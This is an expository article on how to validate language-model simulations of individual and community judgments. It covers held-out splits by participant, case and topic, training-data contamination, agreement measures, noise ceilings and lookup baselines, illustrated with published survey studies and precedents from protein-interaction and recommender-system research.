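# Held-out tests and training-data contamination in validating simulated community judgments

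## Simulated community judgments and what a held-out test measures

A simulated judgment is a language model's prediction of how a particular person or group would judge a case. The case may be a survey question, a policy statement, or a short scenario in which an AI assistant does something and people say whether it should have. To predict the view of a whole community, such as a city's residents or a product's users, researchers can simulate its members one at a time and add up the results, or ask the model for the group's answer directly. They usually check either kind of prediction with a held-out test, in which they collect answers from real people, keep some of those answers away from the model, and see how closely the predictions match the withheld answers.

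Researchers were simulating community judgments before today's chatbots existed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) relates its use of language models as proxies for participants to earlier "virtual democracy" projects, which used ordinary machine learning to predict what stakeholders would want in kidney exchange or food rescue.

People want simulated judgments because cases outnumber answers, usually by a lot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people took part. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each one. But trying out proposed changes to the rules takes "hundreds of thousands of response rankings", by OpenAI's own estimate, and the staff who know what the rules intend cannot produce that many. OpenAI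 had a model do the ranking. (That model stood in for the staff's reading of the rules, and not for the public's opinions, but the shortage of human answers is the same.)

The public's judgments were sparse too. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 986 prompts remained after cleaning, with about 17 participants for each. With roughly 1,000 participants, that is under 2% of the judgments that would exist if everyone had seen every prompt. Spending more on recruitment helps less than one might hope, because people get tired and each extra question adds to the cost. The *Community Alignment*-style survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reached 15,000 people in five countries but covered only 60 prompts.

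### The participants-by-cases table

The design of a held-out test is easiest to see in a table with one row per participant and one column per case. In the invented example below, four people rate four actions by an AI assistant from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (perfectly fine).

| | Medical: gives a painkiller dose for a child | Medical: says a mole in a photo looks harmless | Political: writes a one-sided essay on request | Political: names the candidate it prefers |
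|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Chidi | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Dana | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each cell is one participant's judgment of one case, such as Ben's 4 for the mole, and each column is a case. A topic is a group of cases about the same subject, and this table has two, medical advice and politics. People could reasonably disagree about where a topic ends (the painkiller case might go under parenting). If the community's judgment of a case is the average rating, this small community's judgment of the mole case is 2.5.

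Real survey tables have many missing answers. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) uses the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. Its version of the data has 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions, and most of the survey's questions were asked only once or twice in half a century. The paper treats prediction as filling in the missing answers.

Nobody can check the simulator's prediction for a real blank, so the researcher makes artificial ones. She covers Dana's 2 in the last column, builds the simulator from the other fifteen cells, has it predict the missing rating, and compares the prediction with the 2. Dana's 2 is a held-out judgment, a human judgment kept from the simulator during construction and used only to test it. One cell is very little evidence, so a real test covers hundreds or thousands. The division of the table into cells for building and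 cells for testing is called the split.

Agreement on the covered cells is evidence about the real blanks only if the two are alike in the ways that affect the simulator's accuracy, and if the simulator had no access to the covered answers from another source.

### Three routes from an answer to the simulator

An answer can get in through fitting, through the prompt, or through pretraining.

Fitting means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the study's data. Kim and Lee fit a list of 50 numbers to each respondent, so that people with similar patterns of answers get similar lists, and combine that list with a language model's representation of the question text. Fine-tuning means fitting an already trained language model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In full fine-tuning, the model's own parameters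 change. Kim and Lee point out that the word also covers lighter methods, including theirs, which freeze the language model and train only small parts attached to it. The difference hardly matters for a held-out test, because if Dana's 2 was among the training examples, either kind of fine-tuning has moved some parameter toward reproducing it.

The prompt carries conditioning information, which is whatever the model is given about a person before it predicts. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, built one simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey. Each prompt contained that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, followed by the questions that would be new in 2026. The model's parameters did not change, so all the information specific to a person was in the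 prompt.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Other stages follow, such as training on instructions and on human ratings of the model's replies. Suppose the invented survey above had been real and its data had been posted online. The pretraining text might include Dana's answer of 2, or a news article giving the share of people who objected to an assistant with a favorite candidate. Either could make the simulator look better than it would on new cases.

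The split keeps the held-out judgments out of fitting and prompting, because the researcher does both. It can't keep them out of pretraining, which the developer finished before the researcher split the data, and the model may have trained on another copy of the table. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, call the missing condition "no training leakage", meaning no overlap between the test material and the material the model trained on. They count every stage of the developer's training, and "pretraining data" here refers to data from all of those stages.

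Researchers can find out very little about the training data of the largest commercial models. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that developers of these models typically disclose only a training cutoff, the date after which they say the data contains little or nothing. Ludwig and colleagues cite work that casts doubt on the stated dates, and they warn that developers may keep fine-tuning a closed model after release. A cutoff is therefore useful, but researchers have to rely on the developer's claim about it.

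### "Held out" when the model is only prompted

In ordinary machine learning, a held-out answer is one that wasn't used to set the model's parameters. This definition doesn't work for a simulator like the Baltimore one, where none of the study's data were used to set parameters. That alone doesn't make every answer held out, for two reasons.

The prompt may already contain the answer to a test item. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which simulates individual human judges, prevents this in a simple way, by never using test items as examples in the prompt. Each judge had labeled 100 items. The prompt could include one to eight examples drawn from 40 of them, and the test used the other 60.

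Near-copies are harder to keep out. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, prompted a model with two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults. They withheld each person's answers to the target questions and dropped survey questions from the test when these overlapped substantially with other survey questions or with the interview. For personality items, they removed every item from the same category as the one being predicted. Even so, by their own estimate, the interviews contain the answer to about one scored survey item in ten and give some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Whether that is a flaw depends on how the simulation will be used. A user who will have a two-hour interview with every member of the community can fairly count the accuracy that comes from what people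 say in it, but a user who will have only ages and postcodes cannot.

The other reason is that researchers fit prompts by hand. A researcher who tries ten wordings and keeps the one that best matches the human answers has used those answers to build the simulator, even though no model parameters changed. Bafna and colleagues chose their model, prompt and settings using data from earlier years and froze them before any 2026 answers came in. So for a prompted model, a judgment is held out if it doesn't appear in the prompt, verbatim or closely paraphrased, and didn't influence the wording of the prompt or the choice of model.

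Written criteria also need to be tested on held-out data. Hitzig and her colleagues at OpenAI had participants write down what a good response to each prompt should do, then used these criteria to predict which responses people would prefer. They tested the predictions in a second study, with 982 people and newly written responses to 140 of the prompts. The rankings from the original study would have made a poor test because the people who gave them had written the criteria after seeing the same responses. In the second study, people preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

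### Measures of agreement

Four measures cover most published results.

- Accuracy is the share of held-out cells in which the predicted answer is exactly the human one.
- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between prediction and answer, in units of the rating scale, so lower is better.
- Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, measures how well two orderings match, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
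- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) applies to yes-or-no answers and is the probability that the simulator gives a randomly chosen "yes" a higher score than a randomly chosen "no"; guessing gives 0.5.

The same predictions can score well on rank correlation and poorly on absolute error. The average ratings in the invented table are 3.75, 2.5, 4.0 and 1.5. A simulator that predicts 4.5, 3.5, 4.75 and 2.5 gets the order exactly right (ρ = 1), but its ratings are too high in every case, with an MAE of almost 0.9 on a five-point scale. The Baltimore study found a milder mismatch between measures. The simulator ranked the 22 new questions by average answer fairly well (ρ = 0.71), but the spread of simulated answers differed detectably from the spread of human answers on 20 of them.

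A score doesn't mean much without a simple baseline. Park and colleagues got 60.4% accuracy on the General Social Survey from a model given only people's demographics, but predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone gets 59.3%.

### The noise ceiling

Human answers are noisy because people contradict themselves and a sample only approximates the community. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement with these answers that even a perfect predictor could reach, and it can be well below 100%.

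One way to estimate the ceiling for group-level results is to compare people with people. Bafna and colleagues randomly split their 1,161 respondents from 2026 into halves 1,000 times and correlated the two halves' rankings of the questions. For average answers, the correlation was 0.98, so the simulator's 0.71 reflects real error on its part. For the difference between conservatives and liberals, the correlation was only 0.35, which makes the simulator's 0.08 harder to interpret. For the difference between full-time workers and the unemployed, the simulator scored 0.57, above the estimated ceiling of 0.55. This can happen because each half contains only half the people, so it is noisier than the full sample used to score the simulator.

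When simulating individuals, researchers often ask the same people again to see how consistent their answers are. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues matched their own earlier survey answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks, compared with 72.8% for the best prompted simulation. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports a similar gap on 68 questions, with 0.82 for people and 0.76 for the model. It also finds that the questions people answer inconsistently tend to be the ones the model gets wrong.

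Retest agreement is a good benchmark, but it is not a ceiling on a simulator's accuracy. Some people change their minds between the two sittings, which lowers agreement, and random variation in their answers lowers it further. Suppose Ben answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, at random. Two of his answers will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulator that always predicts "yes" for him will be right 80% of the time. A simulator can therefore beat the retest figure without having seen the answers in training.

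When the target is an average over several raters, its reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between cases rather than the raters' quirks. Under classical measurement theory, a predictor free of rater noise can't be expected to correlate with the average more strongly than the square root of that reliability. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses this result to set its ceiling. With a reliability of 0.81, the limit is 0.90, even for a perfect model. Asking more people about each case raises the limit.

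## Matching the split to the claim

A validation should start with a written statement of the claim that the test has to support. "The simulator predicts our community well" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, given a resident's earlier ratings of medical cases, the simulator predicts her rating of a medical case that nobody has rated, and does so more accurately than her own average rating. This version specifies the people, the cases, the information the simulator receives and the baseline it has to beat.

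The right split depends on what data the simulator will have when it predicts a judgment in use. It may or may not have other judgments from the same person. It may have other people's judgments of the same case, judgments only of other cases on the same topic, or neither. These make six combinations, and the held-out judgments should come from the same combination as the intended use.

A participant counts as known if the simulator had some of that person's judgments, through fitting or through the prompt. Having only their age and postcode isn't enough. A case counts as known if the simulator had anyone's judgment of it. Whether a participant or case is known therefore depends on the simulator as well as on the table. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, hid a different random set of answers for each respondent to two surveys about vehicles, which looks like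 a random-cell split. But their language models saw only one respondent's remaining answers at a time, so every hidden question was a new case as far as the study's own data went.

### Six combinations of participant and case

| Tested cells | What a good score supports | A use that needs it | What people wrongly take it to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known participant, known case (random-cell split) | The simulator can fill the blanks in this table | Completing a survey that showed each person a random subset of the cases | It can predict ratings of cases that nobody has rated |
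| New participant, known case (participant split) | It can extend the ratings of these cases to other members of the community | Estimating how residents outside a panel would rate the panel's cases | It can predict this community on other cases |
| Known participant, new case on a known topic (case split) | It can predict these people on more cases of the same kind | Follow-up questions for a panel | It can predict these people on any subject |
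| New participant, new case on a known topic (participant and case splits together) | It can predict other members on more cases of the same kind | Trying out a revised medical-advice rule on all of a product's users | It can predict them on subjects missing from the building data |
| Known participant, new topic (topic split) | It can use a person's answers on some subjects to predict others | Putting an issue that has just come up to a simulated panel | It can do this for people who have given no answers |
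| New participant, new topic (participant and topic splits together) | It can predict members of this community on subjects missing from the building data | Screening a rule on a subject that no survey has covered | It can do this for other communities, or in later years |

The mistakes in the last column are easy to make because a score looks the same whichever split produced it.

Some researchers choose the split to match how the simulation will be used. *Aplaud* (2026) addresses known participants and unseen questions, because survey organizations often want to ask the original respondents follow-up questions, but contacting them again is expensive and some have dropped out. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) sets a harder task in a Mandarin-language political survey. The model gets a person's answers to one set of questions and predicts their attitudes on topics outside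 that set.

A developer who wants to know what the public would think of a new rule for an AI system usually needs the fourth or sixth row. Most of the public never took part in the consultation, and the cases that matter were often written afterwards.

### New periods and new populations

All six rows assume that the community and the date stay the same between test and use. If the simulator will predict next year's judgments, the researcher should build it from judgments up to some date and test it on later ones. A random-cell split of a ten-year survey doesn't do this, because the building data contain other answers from the same year as nearly every tested answer, and those answers already reflect any shift in opinion that year. A split by date supports a claim only about the interval it covered, so a test one year ahead is weak evidence of accuracy five years ahead.

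A participant split tests a model on new members of the same community, so it gives no direct evidence about a new population, such as the residents of another country. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) fine-tuned a language model on answers to nine questions from the European Social Survey's 21-question scale of personal values. They then tested it on the other twelve questions, on countries left out of training, and on both together. The twelve test questions measure different values from the nine used in training. They measured error as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and human distributions of answers to each question, where 0 means that the two are identical.

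After fine-tuning, one of the two base models had an error of 0.014 for known questions in new countries, 0.024 for new questions in known countries, and 0.038 when both were new. Before fine-tuning, its errors were 0.084, 0.075 and 0.078. The three test sets were about equally hard at that point, so the later differences reflect how much of the training carried over. In this survey, it carried over better to new countries than to new questions. The result for new countries may be close to a best case, because countries in the same survey programme answer the same carefully translated questionnaire and many are neighbors.

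### Why easier splits flatter a simulator

Some of the agreement under an easy split comes from averages that anyone could look up. To see how much, write each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + topic + case + participant + participant-by-topic + remainder

- The topic part is how far ratings on this topic tend to lie above or below the overall average.
- The case part is how far this case lies above or below the average for its topic.
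- The participant part is how generous this person is in general, compared with other people.
- The participant-by-topic part is how much more or less generous the person is on this topic than usual.
- The remainder is everything else, including the person's reaction to this particular case and plain inconsistency.

The variance of the ratings is their average squared distance from the overall average. If the five parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total, and each part has a share of it. Suppose the shares are 0.20 for topic, 0.20 for case within topic, 0.15 for participant, 0.20 for participant-by-topic and 0.25 for the remainder. (These are invented, and real ones vary from survey to survey.)

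A simulator could predict ratings by only looking up averages, without ever reading a case. Its score is the share of variance it explains, which is 1 minus the ratio of its mean squared error to the variance of the ratings. The score is 0 for always predicting the overall average and 1 for perfect prediction. With enough data the averages are precise, so the simulator fully recovers each part of the variance for which it has data and none of the other parts. Its score is then the sum of the shares it recovers.

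| Tested cells | Best lookup | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Known participant, known case | The case's average, plus the person's usual distance from other people on the topic | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.75 |
| New participant, known case | The case's average | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Known participant, new case on a known topic | The person's own average on the topic | 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.55 |
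| New participant, new case on a known topic | The topic's average | 0.20 |
| Known participant, new topic | The person's own average over all known topics | 0.15 |
| New participant, new topic | The overall average | 0 |

In the invented table of four people and four cases, Dana rated the mole case 3, and the other three people averaged 2.33. If only Dana's rating is held out, the lookup predicts 2.67, because she was 0.33 above the others on the painkiller case. If Dana is new, it predicts 2.33. If the mole case is new, it predicts 4, her rating for the painkiller case. If medicine as a whole is new, it predicts 2.5, her average on politics. If both Dana and medicine are new, it predicts 2.83, the other three people's average on politics. That last prediction happens to come closest even though it uses the least relevant data, so a single cell isn't enough to judge by.

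Here, a table of averages achieves an explained share of 0.75, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 between predicted and actual ratings. A reader who saw that correlation reported for a simulator in a paper would probably conclude that the simulator captured people's values well.

Unlike the lookup, a language model can read a new case and estimate how people will rate it, and it can use information in the prompt about a new participant. It may also explain some of the remainder, though not the part that comes from inconsistency. When participant and topic are both new, the lookup scores 0, so anything the simulator explains has to come from abilities like these or from contamination.

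Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found a lookup effect of this kind in real data. They fine-tuned a language model on 147,297 ratings that 2,614 people gave to texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding each rater's ID number to the input improved the predictions a lot when the test texts were new but the raters had appeared in the training data, and gave almost no gain when the raters were new. An ID number only links a person's ratings to each other, so the model must have used it to learn how each rater tended to rate.

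If the claim is only about the community's average judgment of each case, averaging over many people removes the participant parts and nearly all of the remainder, leaving topic and case with equal shares of 0.20. A lookup of topic averages then explains half the variance for new cases on known topics and none of it for new topics. For known cases, a lookup of case averages explains nearly all of it, even if all the tested participants are new. In the Baltimore survey, a simulator that copied the average answers of half the respondents could rank the questions almost exactly as the other half did. A participant split therefore barely tests a claim about community averages, and the researcher has to hold out cases or topics.

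### A baseline for each split

A simulator's score is hard to interpret without knowing what the best lookup achieves under the same split. With the invented shares, a simulator that explains 0.60 of the variance under a random-cell split does worse than a table of averages, while one that explains 0.30 for known participants on new topics does twice as well as the averages available there.

For the same reason, a researcher can't run only the hardest test and assume the result covers easier uses. A simulator that explains 30% of the variance on every test would be impressive when the participant and topic are both new, but it would be a poor way to fill in missing survey answers.

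*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the baseline matters. It uses data from 210 experiments in which people read one of several versions of a text (the conditions) and then answered questions (the outcomes). Separate tests held out conditions, outcomes and whole studies. The figures below are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far the simulated distribution of answers is from the human one on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better. All model results are for Llama 3 8B.

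| | New conditions | New outcomes | New studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 0.219 | 0.224 | 0.219 |
| Best fine-tuned version | 0.063 | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| Uniform guess | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.203 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.125 |

Fine-tuning's improvement over the original model shrinks as the test gets harder, from 71% for new conditions to 49% for new outcomes and 30% for new studies. But the original model did worse than a uniform guess in all three tests, and the scores for both the uniform guess and the estimated best vary by test. Measured from the uniform guess toward the estimated best, the fine-tuned model covered about 65% of the distance for new outcomes and 64% for new studies, so most of the decline between those two disappears.

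For new conditions, the model beat the estimated best possible score, which comes from resampling the human answers and isn't a strict limit. This is probably because the training data contained answers to the same questions from people in the experiment's other conditions. If changing the text shifts answers only a little, copying those answers would already work well. Copying them is the right baseline for this split, and it would be much harder to beat than the uniform guess that Kolluri and colleagues used.

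Studies of "digital twins", which are simulations of particular individuals, have a similar problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.748 for twins built from rich data about each person, which was not significantly better than the accuracy of simulations given only the person's demographics. The correlation across people between twins' answers and their humans' answers averaged only 0.197. This measure compares people's answers to the same question, so a twin gains nothing by giving the most common answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also found that many of the models it tested on personality questionnaires had low average error because their predictions stayed close to population averages.

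A person's own average isn't always the toughest simple baseline for a new case, because survey questions often resemble one another. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl used a method that chooses the answer closest in meaning to one the person has already given, according to a numerical measure of sentence similarity. On a survey about automated vehicles, all three language models they tried beat it. On a survey about light electric vehicles, none did when the models had only about four of a person's 21 answers. (The first survey's data are public and the second's are not, so contamination may explain part of the difference.)

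### Precedents in biology and recommender systems

Biologists ran into this problem when predicting which pairs of proteins interact. The usual test split the known pairs at random. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted the test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither had appeared in training, and scored seven methods on each class. Ding, Tang and Guo (2016), in *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences*, list the resulting AUCs, which for human proteins ranged from 0.56 to 0.85 when both proteins had appeared in training, from 0.53 to 0.64 when one had, and from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.59 when neither had.

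When the pairs were split at random, both proteins had already appeared in the training data for more than 99% of test pairs. Among the roughly 241 million possible pairs of human proteins, both were known in only 19.2%, one in 49.2% and neither in 31.6%. The method that did best under the random split had an AUC of 0.85 when both proteins were known, 0.60 when one was new and 0.58 when both were new. Weighting these AUCs by each group's share of all possible pairs gives about 0.64. That figure is only a rough guide, because AUCs don't strictly average.

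The method that scored best under the random split was also the wrong choice for some uses. On human proteins, the method that ranked fifth of seven under that split was the best for pairs with one new protein. Li and Ilie (2017), in *SPRINT*, later found a similar reversal across seven data sets. The method by Ding and colleagues had the highest AUCs when both proteins were known, but Li and Ilie's own method had the highest when at least one was new.

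Part of the explanation is that some proteins appeared more often among the interacting pairs in the training data than among the non-interacting ones, so a method could predict interactions by recognizing those proteins, without learning anything about how proteins fit together. Park and Marcotte made new data sets that suppressed this cue. On the human version, the leading method's score for pairs of known proteins fell from 0.85 to 0.60, the same as its score for pairs with one new protein.

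They recommended a separate score for each class. They considered a random split fine for someone who only cares about pairs of known proteins, as long as the paper mentions the limitation. When the two members of a pair are different kinds of thing, such as a protein and a drug, there are four classes, because it matters which one is new. The same is true of participants and cases, and dividing new cases into those on known topics and those on new topics makes six classes.

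Researchers still pool these classes. *Pharmacogenomic Knowledge Graph Augmentation for Graph Neural Network-Based Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* (2026) compares a random split of drug pairs with one that holds out whole drugs, and calls the difference in scores "AUC inflation". The test set for the held-out drugs mixes pairs containing one new drug with pairs containing two, so its score averages over an easier and a harder task.

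In recommender systems, which predict what a user will buy or watch, the corresponding term is cold start. *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations* (Schein, Popescul and colleagues, 2002) used it for items that nobody in the community had rated yet. *Dyadic Prediction Using a Latent Feature Log-Linear Model* (Menon and Elkan, 2010) applies it to any pair in which at least one member is missing from the training data. A system that identifies users and items only by ID number has little basis for predicting such pairs, so it needs what the 2010 paper calls side-information, such as a description of the item. For a simulator of judgments, the side-information is the text of the case and whatever the prompt contains about the person. A warm-start test, in which the user and the item both appear in the training data, corresponds to a random-cell split.

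It isn't obvious in advance whether new people or new items will be harder to predict. *Cold-start recommendation through granular association rules* (2013) found new items easier than new users, and the combination hardest. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order with recommenders built on language models. New users caused a moderate drop in performance, and new items often caused a dramatic one. But the system could read between 1 and 10 past choices by each new user before predicting the next one, while nobody in the training data had chosen the new items. The order also depends on how much of the variance comes from people and how much from cases. In the invented example, the lookup is left with 0.55 for a new case on a known topic and 0.40 for a new participant, but the order would reverse if cases differed more and people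 less.

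## Holding out participants

A participant split keeps all of each tested participant's judgments out of the data used to build the simulation. Choosing test rows at random doesn't guarantee this, because one person can fill several rows and some people's answers are closely related.

### Dividing the people

The researcher should assign each person to either the building data or the test data before doing anything else with the data. All of that person's records go to the same set, including answers from every wave of a panel, interview transcripts, free-text comments and pilot ratings. If Dana's answers from last year stay in the building data while this year's go into the test, the simulator can learn how Dana tends to answer, and the score no longer measures how well it predicts people who are not in the building data.

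Linked people should also stay on the same side of the split. Members of a household often share a religion, an income and a view of politics, so if Ana and Ben are married, a model fitted to Ana's answers has an advantage in predicting Ben's. Some people also hold two accounts on a paid survey site and answer twice. A practical method is to link any two records that share an account, a device, a payment address or a home address, and put each connected set of records on one side. This method will miss some linked people. In the study by Park and colleagues, the web server counted 1,553 people who finished the first wave and the recruitment firm counted 1,458, partly because the firm couldn't match some of them to its roster.

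Participants whose answers helped choose the prompt belong with the data used to build the simulation, not the data used to test it. Park and colleagues chose their prompt and model settings using 64 participants, who then stayed in the evaluation sample. Removing them changes accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points, so keeping them did little harm, but checking this required a record of who they were.

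A random split can also leave almost nobody from a small group in the test. The same sample of 1,052 people includes 24 who didn't finish high school. If a random fifth of the sample goes into the test, it will include about five of them on average, but two or fewer in roughly one split in nine. Stratifying avoids this. The researcher first sorts people into groups, then draws test participants from each group separately, taking a larger share of the small groups if necessary and weighting them back down in the overall score.

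Another option is five-fold cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the participants into five groups and builds the simulator five times, each time leaving out one group and testing on it. All 24 people then count toward the result, but their 150 answers each don't amount to 3,600 independent observations.

### New people, new groups and new communities

A random participant split supports a fairly modest claim about more people of the kinds already sampled. Centaur is a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Hullman and colleagues class its performance on held-out participants as "in-sample" and reserve "out-of-sample" for experiments that were missing from the training data.

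A stronger claim is that the simulator works for a group from which it has no data. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the distribution of answers in each of 22 groups, such as people living in the South. They fine-tuned models to output that distribution when given a question and a group. They tested the models on about 500 questions from 14 other waves of the Pew panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The figures are Wasserstein distances, so lower is better.

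| | Unseen Pew waves | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The smaller fine-tuned model closed about half the gap between a uniform guess and the resampled human answers on both surveys. The larger one closed 57% of the gap on the Pew waves and 64% on the General Social Survey. Performance therefore did not drop when the survey changed. But both surveys sample American adults, so the second test changed the questionnaire but not the community.

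Suh and colleagues tested unseen groups with the smaller model on the unseen Pew waves, so both the groups and the questions were new. On average, fine-tuning closed 46.7% of the gap between the prompted model's error and the error of resampled human answers for the 22 training groups, and 44.7% for four age groups left out of training.

This is a good result, but only the groups' labels were unseen. The training data had no separate distribution for adults under 30, yet their answers still contributed to the distributions for Southerners and every other group they belonged to. The test shows that the model can handle a group description it wasn't trained on. It is weaker evidence of how the model handles people whom no survey reached, such as those without internet access. To test that, a researcher would have to remove a group's members from the data entirely and recompute the other groups'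 distributions.

The fine-tuned model might also have learned how Americans answer in general and ignored the group in the prompt. To check, Suh and colleagues compared the real answers of one education group with the model's predictions for another. In the human data, two groups differ more in their answers the further apart they are in schooling. Unlike the original model's predictions, the fine-tuned model's predictions followed that pattern across six education groups, although it had trained on only two of them.

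It also helps to compare the simulation with a simple baseline that gives every group the national population's answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) makes this comparison on held-out questions, using total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions). The baseline missed the groups' real answers by 0.0556 on average, and the simulation missed by 0.0449. The baseline was already close because groups within a country usually don't differ much. The paper also measures whether the simulator gets the direction of group differences right. The simulator scored 84.3% on a set of opinion questions, where giving every group the same answer would score 50%.

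To support a claim about a new community, the researcher has to leave out whole communities, so the number of communities matters more than the number of people. A survey of 15,000 people in five countries allows only five such tests. A test is probably easier when the data used to build the simulation include close neighbors of the community left out, as in the European Social Survey test.

### What the model knows about a held-out person

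A simulator can't distinguish one held-out person from another without some description of them, so the difficulty of the test depends heavily on what the prompt says about each person. If the prompt includes a participant's earlier answers, that participant is no longer new to the simulator. A validation report should therefore say whose data were used to fit the simulator and what the prompt contained.

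Park and colleagues varied the description while keeping the people and the questions the same. Their main simulations used Claude Opus 5.5 without fine-tuning, and the scores below cover 150 questions from the General Social Survey. Retest-normalized accuracy is accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The last column uses the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone as a baseline, and gives the share of the gap between that baseline and the retest rate that the simulations closed.

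| Information about the person | Accuracy | Retest-normalized | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | about 0.75 | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.76 | 2% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
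| Person's own retest | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Predicting the same answer for everyone already gets a normalized score of about 0.75, so a score of 0.88 can look better than it is. The last column is a better guide to how much the simulation gained from knowing the person.

The same problem affects the best-known result from this study, which first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Later papers often quote its finding that simulations built from interviews predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers on a retest. In the revised paper, which leaves out questions that overlap with the interview, the older model (GPT-4o) gets 83% with interviews and 71% with demographic facts, or 65.6% and 56.2% in raw accuracy. The demographic simulations therefore did worse than the constant guess, which scored 59.3%. The interview simulations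 beat the demographic ones by 9.4 points but the constant guess by only 6.3. With the newer model, they beat the constant guess by 10.1 points.

The revised paper also includes a five-fold participant split. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on four-fifths of the participants, including their answers to the test questions, and tested it on the other fifth. The fine-tuned model reached 62.2% when given only demographic facts about each person and 75.2% when given interviews and survey answers. Without fine-tuning, the same model reached 69.0% with the interviews and survey answers. Fine-tuning on about 840 other people's answers to each question therefore added about 6 points, and using interviews and survey answers instead of only demographic facts added 13.

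Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, simulated people from their earlier survey answers. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three waves, then repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth wave about two weeks later. The 88 test questions came from classic experiments on biases in judgment and a study of product prices. Each prompt contained the person's other answers from the first three waves, so this tested known participants on new cases. The simulations scored 71.7% and the participants' own retest answers scored 81.7%, a ratio of about 88%.

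That ratio needs to be read even more carefully than the one from Park and colleagues. For answers on a scale, Toubia and colleagues defined accuracy as 1 minus the distance between prediction and answer, divided by the length of the scale, so predicting the midpoint of a slider always scores at least 50%. Random guessing scored 59.2% overall, which is 72% of the retest figure. They didn't report a baseline that gives everyone the typical answer, so their result doesn't show how much the simulations gained from information about the individual.

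Later work suggests that the gain from richer data depends on the task. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, whose 19 studies used the same panel, found no significant gain in average accuracy from rich data over demographics. Park and colleagues repeated one of that paper's checks on their own data, comparing each simulation with the real person and with a generic simulation that had no personal information. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. But richer descriptions did not improve results in economic games with real money, where no prompted simulation had a lower average error than predicting the sample mean.

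The test should use the description that will be available in practice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that both of these studies needed data collected specifically to build the simulations, which most organizations don't have. Running the test twice on the same people, once with a thin description and once with a rich one, as *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) does, is also useful because it shows how much the extra information affects accuracy.

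### When the description contains the answer

A richer description is more likely to include the answer to a test question. For example, the General Social Survey asks respondents whether their mother worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up. The interview script used by Park and colleagues includes a nearly identical question.

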